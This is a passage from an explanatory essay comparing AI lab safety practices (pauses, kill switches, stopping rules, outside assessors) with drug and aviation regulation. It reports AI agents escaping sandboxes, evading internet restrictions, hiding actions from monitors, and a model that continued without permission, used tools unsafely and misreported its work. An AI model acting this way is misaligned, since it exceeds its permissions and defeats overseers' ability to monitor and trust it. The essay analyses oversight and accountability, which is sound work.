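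In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits on capability. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model exceeded each limit. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, reports that the limits would rest partly on perplexity, a numerical measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

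### Pledges and pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The change has a serious argument behind it, because if one careful company stops and its rivals continue, the most capable models may come from companies that take fewer precautions. But the condition is least likely to be met when the race is closest. If three companies within a few weeks of one another all adopt the same policy, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, however dangerous their models are.

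Companies can still stop without a rule requiring it. In August, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and, according to InfoCom, said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

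OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer for different reasons. After its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks. The Preparedness Framework required the separate August slowdown in work on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

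A written threshold therefore affected what OpenAI did with Astra, but the two-week pause was not based on one. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping" progress on safety. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of aligned behaviour, without saying how much would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

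The next pause came in September, after a research model in training got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

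During OpenAI's 11-day pause, the AI agents that tested its barriers escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws they found. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the agents had found no internet route that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. These results are much better evidence than the passage of 11 days. But testing that keeps finding flaws needs a criterion for stopping. OpenAI could have required, say, 300 consecutive attempts without an escape, which by the rule of three would suggest a success rate below about 1% for attacks of the same kind.

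Outside reviewers were less sure of the result. During an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. Three weeks after training resumed, neither organisation had verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

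### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of test results stopping a finished model. The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The model was less "lazy" than its predecessor when tasks became difficult, but it was more likely to continue without permission, use outside tools unsafely, and misreport what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

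OpenAI has not published the safety standard it applied. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not name. The working rule may have been that a new model should be no less safe than the last. Drug researchers similarly use non-inferiority trials to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Small losses within that margin can accumulate. If each release may misbehave up to 5% more often than the one before, the tenth release after the original could misbehave about 63% more often than the original.

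*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions. This makes sense, but it brings back the problem of repeated looks. Suppose an unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing the tests by luck. If the company makes five such versions and releases the first that passes, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Further training may make the model safer, and tests that the developers have not used to guide that training would help show whether it has.

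The table compares these decisions with ILLUMINATE.

| Decision | Was the criterion numerical? | Was it public? | Was it fixed beforehand? | Was it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILLUMINATE, 2006 | Yes, P below 0.01 for deaths | Published with the results | Yes | The committee advised; Pfizer decided |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | No | Yes | Yes | OpenAI must add safeguards, but judges whether they suffice |
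| Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause | No | Yes | Yes | Only until Anthropic changed its policy |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | No | Yes | Yes | No duty to pause without a significant lead |
| OpenAI's August pauses | No | The Critical level was; the standard for restarting was not | Only for Astra | The framework required the Astra slowdown; the two-week pause was voluntary |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | Only in general terms | No sign of it | No |
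| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI compared test results but gave no pass mark | No | Unclear | OpenAI followed it, but could have chosen otherwise |

None of the AI decisions was based on a numerical criterion that outsiders could have checked in advance. The decisions were not necessarily wrong, since OpenAI gave up a planned product in one case and halted valuable research in others, and a rigid rule might not have covered its reasons. But outsiders can't tell how bad results would have to be for a company to stop next time, particularly if a competitor had just released something better.

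### Being able to stop

Control Room, the system behind OpenAI's 35-second limit, gives every research job an identity number. Whenever a job needs a model's output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. Once someone cancels permission, the model produces nothing more for that job, even if the rest of the program keeps running. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and that all requests fail if Control Room itself goes down. The system covers research, while released models have separate shutdown systems.

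This brake is well designed because it does not rely on the research program to obey an order to stop. But a person or a system still has to give the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also reports that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or said how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

OpenAI had announced something closer to a stopping rule in August. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who wants to continue, and everyone knows the deadline in advance.

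The September incident showed how such a rule can fail. The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before staff shut it down manually. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A faster switch would have stopped the run sooner, but preventing the confusion required a clearer rule or staff who had practised using the existing one.

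OpenAI has since proposed more rules of this kind for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines also call for thresholds that block a run and alerts that pause it automatically. But the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, so they would not determine when the company halts a release.

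### A stopping rule for Model H

Such a rule could be simple. Suppose the developer of Model H, the hypothetical assistant that can operate a user's computer, decides that 10 severe incidents per million sessions are acceptable and 20 are not. A severe incident might be deleting a user's files or sending private data to a stranger. The developer accepts a 5% chance of stopping a model whose true rate is 10, and a 10% chance of widening access to one whose true rate is 20.

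It can then use a method that Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, the sequential probability ratio test. After each session, the company asks how much more likely the results so far would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. Each incident doubles that ratio, because incidents are twice as common at the unacceptable rate. Each session without an incident lowers it slightly. After *n* million sessions and *x* incidents, the ratio is

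2ˣ × e^(−10*n*).

Wald showed that the company can keep to roughly its chosen error rates by stopping when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05, or 18, and widening access when it falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. Taking logarithms turns these limits into two parallel lines. The company stops if the number of incidents reaches 4.2 + 14.4*n*, and widens access if the number is at or below 14.4*n* − 3.2. Between the lines, the company leaves access unchanged and keeps counting.

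| Sessions so far | Stop at | Widen at |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 incidents or more | Too early |
| 250,000 | 8 or more | 0 |
| 1 million | 19 or more | 11 or fewer |
| 4 million | 62 or more | 54 or fewer |

Even with no incidents, the company has to wait for about 225,000 sessions before it can widen access, but five incidents in the first 50,000 would be enough to stop the release. The company can check the results after every session without raising the chance of a false alarm above the planned level, because the limits already account for repeated checks. For a model at either the acceptable or the unacceptable incident rate, the test would take roughly 650,000 sessions on average to reach a decision. A conventional test with similar error rates and a single check at the end would need about 1.2 million.

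The test is easy to calculate, but it assumes that the company can count severe incidents, that it hears about all of them promptly, and that one incident does not make another more likely.

If users report only half of all incidents, a model with an unacceptable rate of 20 per million will produce the same number of reports as an acceptable one. The test would then lead the company to widen access about 95% of the time. Underreporting is likely because some users will never notice that Model H has sent their data elsewhere. The company could estimate the shortfall by examining a random sample of sessions in detail, if users had agreed.

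Late reports are just as dangerous. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions a day and incident reports take a week to arrive. By the third day, the company would have enough sessions and no reported incidents, so the model would pass the test for wider access however bad it was. The company should therefore count only sessions that are at least a week old, much as researchers in a first human trial should wait to see how one volunteer reacts before dosing the next.

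Incidents may also come in clusters. One malicious website could trick Model H into deleting files in dozens of sessions within an hour. If incidents always came in groups of four, a model with an acceptable average rate would have an 11% chance of reaching the limit at the one-million-session look alone. The company had planned to keep that chance to 5% across all looks. It could count each cause once instead of each incident, but then a flaw that harmed a thousand people would count the same as one that harmed a single person. The company would therefore need a second limit on how much harm any one cause may do.

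The company also has to define "severe" before it sees the incidents, because at one million sessions, reclassifying one incident as minor would lower the count from 19 to 18 and let the release continue. The test also treats all severe incidents alike, which is reasonable for lost files but not for an attack on a hospital's computers. For harms on that scale, the company would need a separate rule that stops the release after a single incident.

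## Who reviews the evidence, and how independent are they?

A stopping rule for Model H would do little good if the person counting incidents wanted a low count. The developer's own staff might want one, since the company makes money from wider access. Drug and aircraft regulators handle this by having other people examine the evidence, although companies choose or pay many of those people.

### Reviewers of a drug trial

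Before a US drug trial can enrol anyone, an ethics board must approve the plan. Federal rules require the board to have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The board considers whether the risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, and whether volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to. It reviews the trial again at least once a year and can suspend it.

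Some boards belong to the hospital or university that runs the trial, and others are businesses that charge drug companies for reviews. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent three commercial boards a fake plan for a trial of a surgical gel that didn't exist. Two rejected the plan and one approved it. A company refused by one board may therefore find a more lenient one.

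During a large trial, a data monitoring committee may watch the results, as in ILLUMINATE. Its members see how patients in each group are doing, while the company, the doctors and the patients usually don't know who is taking the drug. The company normally chooses and pays the members, but they should have no financial interest in the outcome. The FDA recommends such committees for many large trials but requires them only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent.

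A committee can also correct the company. On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. The monitoring board, which a US government institute had set up, objected that the company might have used outdated results. The institute made the objection public within a day, and AstraZeneca soon revised the figure to 76%. The difference was small, but the board could spot the problem because it had the full data, and it could report the problem to a government body.

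When a company applies to sell a drug, the FDA receives data on individual patients as well as the company's summary. Its statisticians can redo the analysis, and its inspectors can compare hospital records with what the company submitted. In 2010, an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, reviewed patient records from a trial of the diabetes drug Avandia and argued that the maker had failed to count some heart problems. Researchers at Duke University later reclassified the events and broadly confirmed the original result. Marciniak may have been wrong about the drug, but others could check his argument because they also had the records.

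For difficult decisions, the FDA can ask an advisory committee of outside experts to debate the evidence and vote, usually in public. It doesn't have to follow their advice. In November 2020, no member of one committee would accept a single positive trial as the main evidence that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked. The FDA granted the drug accelerated approval seven months later, and three committee members resigned. That was unusual. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA departed from 22% of committee recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and was stricter than the committee in about three-quarters of those cases.

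### Do company fees affect FDA decisions?

Drug companies have helped pay for FDA reviews since 1992. An application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million, and company fees cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. The company pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it can't take its fee to another US regulator. But Congress must renew the fee programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry first.

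Those terms include target dates for decisions, which may matter more than the money. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Berndt and colleagues (2005) compared drugs approved before and after the fees began and found no significant difference in safety withdrawals. Both findings could be right, since rushed decisions might be worse even if extra reviewers made other decisions better. Neither study shows that a company can buy a favourable decision.

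Having several reviewers also helps less if they all rely on the same documents. Suppose two reviewers each miss one serious flaw in five. If they make their mistakes independently, both will miss a flaw 4% of the time. But if the company's documents leave out the flaw in one case in ten, both will miss it in those cases, and the overall rate rises to about 14%. A third reviewer with the same documents would lower the rate only to about 11%.

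### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA can't check every drawing and test for a new airliner, so US law lets it authorise other people to do some of this work. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees could act on the FAA's behalf, while an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

There is a good case for delegation. A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and many checks are routine. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. A special committee advising the US transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that the system was sound.

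These employees represented the regulator, but Boeing employed them and managed their work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, and this tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

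Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without costly simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. In 2013, Boeing staff noted that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training, so they decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

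The first version of MCAS could move the tail by 0.6 degrees and operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. MCAS could activate repeatedly on a reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

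Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic". A catastrophic rating would have prevented the company from relying on one sensor, because the FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. The lower rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The FAA did not know about that test, although some of the Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf did.

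Information about MCAS also failed to reach some of the FAA staff who needed it. Boeing told some certification staff that it had expanded the software. But the group that decided what training pilots needed still believed that MCAS operated only in rare high-speed conditions, and it agreed to leave the system out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group. Only one of them stood trial, and a jury acquitted him.

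On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software kept pushing the nose down and the pilots kept pulling it back up until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An FAA analysis soon afterwards estimated that the worldwide fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another faulty reading, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

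The US grounded the aircraft three days later, after many other countries had. It returned to US service only after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often the system could activate. Pilots also had to complete the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

In a report published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy and on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It found that cost and schedule pressure had affected safety decisions, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. The FAA and Boeing had maintained that the aircraft complied with the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules, and the way the FAA applied them, were inadequate.

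Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who will act for it. Before it delegates work on a new safety-critical feature, it must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. They may not stop authorised employees from talking to the FAA, and the law penalises interference with those employees.

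In 2024, an expert panel created by the law said that Boeing's reorganisation had made it harder to retaliate against these employees but had left some opportunities to do so.

### Government testing of AI models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Hatheway. It focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Hatheway doubts its independence, partly because it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

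Even so, government testers can find problems that a company has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

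OpenAI had good reason to welcome this finding, since it could fix the flaws and make its product safer. A government tester's independence matters more when a finding would delay a profitable release. A company that dislikes such findings can withdraw from a voluntary agreement. But CAISI is publicly funded, so it at least doesn't need a developer's money to pay its staff.

### METR at Anthropic

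METR does not accept payment for its assessments and depends on donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies give it free access to their models, and it could lose that access in a dispute.

The terms of outside reviews vary widely between projects. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish. Access to a large archive is also much less useful if reviewers have no time to read it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, the team spent only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents.

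Anthropic gave METR longer to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training data, computing figures, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

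Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind that estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

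McCandlish's second reason is serious, because publishing evidence of a danger could make the danger worse. The FDA also keeps trade secrets and patients' records confidential. But the FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, so its review can protect people even if they never see the data. METR can only try to persuade others, which is much harder if it can't publish its best evidence.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not make the company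 act on either finding.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement in which METR would become an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator that works inside the company with access to some internal material. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff got company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model designs. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly.

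Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest can investigate only narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, started in that tier.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years. Two hundred million dollars a year is only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, but it could matter far more to the unit that does the evaluating. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged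 that the money for evaluation should come from a shared or government fund, but said no such fund existed yet.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Constantin reports that the access was to include desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table is based on the terms that thezvi quotes and describes.

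| Assessor | What it will study | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Six people, four months. | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring is still under discussion | Versions of the model from that run, its outputs and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
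| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027. | Selected models, test results, safety documents and researchers | Nothing public about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how to correct unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems | Some lessons, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

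These are useful projects with real access. METR can choose its own questions within the selected run. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than auditing, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models.

But none of the four assessors will have the freedom of an ordinary employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones adds that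 OpenAI can, in many cases, approve the individual members of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms and OpenAI's announcement support much of the magazine's criticism.

Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These rules protect readers from rumours, but they also give OpenAI some control over the evidence it would least like published.

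The 737 MAX shows why these restrictions matter. Suppose that four of Boeing's 1,500 authorised employees knew about the ten-second simulator test. An assessor who interviewed 50 of the 1,500 at random would have had about a 13% chance of meeting one who knew, and would have needed about 240 interviews for an even chance. If Boeing had chosen the 50, the chance could have been zero. An assessor is much more likely to find such a problem if they can search the company's messages or if a worried employee can approach them privately.

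Employees may also be reluctant to do so. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information while working with outsiders, according to thezvi. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

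OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. This is a fair description of a pilot programme, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September. thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

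Even with full access, an assessor would still have to decide what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that outsiders could confirm or refute. An FDA statistician can check whether a trial met the target its designers wrote down. Apollo plans to assess claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion". That is more specific than saying that a model is safe, but there is no agreement on how much evidence would prove it.

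### Promises and audit laws

In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements may well meet those commitments but fall short of what Altman had promised. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't force a signatory to give an auditor better access.

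Illinois has put audit duties for AI developers into law, which makes it harder for a company to abandon audits when they become inconvenient. The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to run adversarial tests, but lets them do some of the testing themselves. A legal duty can't guarantee independence, since the Boeing employees who approved parts of the MAX did so under federal law.

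The table compares the usual arrangements. The FAA row reflects the 2020 reforms.

| Reviewer | Who picks the reviewer? | Who sets the question? | Access to raw data | Right to publish | Who pays? | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | The institution, or the company that hires a board | Federal rules and the board | Mostly plans and safety reports | Rarely publishes | The institution or the company | Yes |
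| Data monitoring committee | Usually the drug company | A charter written before the results | Yes, for each group | Usually reports only to the company | Usually the drug company | Can only recommend stopping |
| FDA | The government | The law and the FDA | Yes, for each patient | Publishes reviews, but not trade secrets | Taxpayers and drug companies | Yes |
| FAA and authorised employees | The FAA picks its staff and approves the company's nominees | The FAA | Yes, but the FAA relies heavily on the company | Not trade secrets | Taxpayers, and the manufacturer for its employees | The FAA can refuse a certificate |
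| CAISI and UK AI Security Institute | The government, with the developer's agreement | The government and the developer | What the developer agrees to share | Some results | Taxpayers | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, within its risk assessment | Much of it, with stated exceptions | Yes, subject to redactions | METR's donors; Anthropic provides access | No |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI and the assessor | Selected material | Varies, with redactions | METR's donors in METR's case | No |

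Drug companies often choose and pay the members of a monitoring committee, so a review is not worthless just because the company chose the reviewer. But the FDA examines the data again before the drug goes on sale. If Apollo or METR finds a serious problem in an AI model, there is no regulator to receive the finding and stop the release.

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a model. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested delays twice without pushback and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. The public knows little about when or why the committee used this power.

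## How are harms found, and products changed or withdrawn, after release?

Even independent reviewers can judge a product only on the evidence that exists before it goes on sale. A trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. If a million patients then take the drug, about 100 will suffer that side effect. Regulators therefore keep looking for harm after approval, and they need a way to change or remove products that prove harmful.

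### Waiting for reports and searching records

The simplest way to find harms after release is to collect reports of them. In the US, doctors and patients may report suspected side effects to the FDA. If a side effect is serious and not on the drug's label, the drug maker must report it within 15 days of learning of it. FDA staff then look for patterns in the reports. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular problem by the share for all other drugs. If 2% of the reports about a new drug mention liver failure, against 0.2% for other drugs, the ratio is 10, which is reason to investigate.

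The ratio doesn't measure how common liver failure is among people who take the drug, because most cases never reach the FDA. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting, which typically found that about 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. Publicity also distorts the number of reports. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, which could have meant that the drug was unusually dangerous or that doctors were watching a new drug unusually closely.

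The FDA investigated reports of serious bleeding in patients taking dabigatran with an early version of Sentinel, a health-record search system that Congress had called for in 2007. Insurers and health systems keep the records on their own computers in a common format. The FDA sends each of them the same program, which might count how many new users of a drug later went to hospital with a bleed, and they send back totals instead of patients' files. The FDA found that serious bleeding was roughly twice as common among new users of warfarin, the older alternative, as among new users of dabigatran. The patients had not been randomly assigned to their drugs, so the comparison did not prove that dabigatran was safer, but it made the reports much less alarming.

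When a question needs a new study, the FDA can order a company to run one after approval as part of Phase 4. The agency can also restrict a drug permanently. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960, yet it returned to the US market in 1998 as a treatment for a complication of leprosy. Doctors, pharmacies and patients must enrol in a programme, and women who could become pregnant need regular pregnancy tests. OpenAI's decision to give Astra's full hacking functions only to approved testers follows similar reasoning, since the product remains dangerous and protection depends on controlling who gets it.

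### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 for arthritis and other pain. The drug appealed because it harmed the stomach less than older painkillers. Merck tested this in a trial called VIGOR, giving about 8,000 patients either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had half as many serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

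Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts and that Vioxx had not damaged them. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right. The trial's results appeared in 2000, and the FDA and Merck added information about heart risks to the label in April 2002. At the time, the FDA had to negotiate label changes with the company because it could not order them.

The evidence that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx came from a trial designed to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel from coming back. Merck gave about 2,600 people either Vioxx or a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patients per year. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

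By then, around 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. They combined the extra risk seen in trials with the number of prescriptions, so the estimate depends on how well the trial patients represented everyone else who took the drug.

Reports from doctors were unlikely to reveal this. At the trial's rates, a doctor with 50 patients taking Vioxx for a year would expect 0.75 heart attacks or similar events among them, compared with 0.39 without the drug. The chance of seeing at least one would rise from 32% to 53%, a difference no doctor could notice. A heart attack in a 65-year-old with arthritis would not have seemed to need a special explanation either. Thalidomide was easier to link to the birth defects it caused because they were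 so unusual, and two doctors independently made the link in 1961.

A search of records could have found the Vioxx problem much sooner. At the trial's rates, 10,000 people on the drug would have about 150 events in a year and 10,000 similar people off it would have 78, a gap nearly five times its standard error. This assumes that the extra risk began at once, whereas Merck maintained that it appeared only after 18 months. Graham's team found an excess in the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group, but did not present the result until August 2004.

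Better detection alone would not have been enough, since the VIGOR trial had produced a warning four years before the withdrawal. Merck lacked a strong reason to investigate that warning quickly while the drug was earning billions of dollars a year. The 2007 law that led to Sentinel also let the FDA order safety studies and label changes.

### Near misses and airworthiness directives

Aviation has a better way of learning from events that harmed nobody. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

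Since 1976, US pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA pays for this reporting system but does not run it, and pilots would probably admit much less to the agency that can take away their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty for it. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

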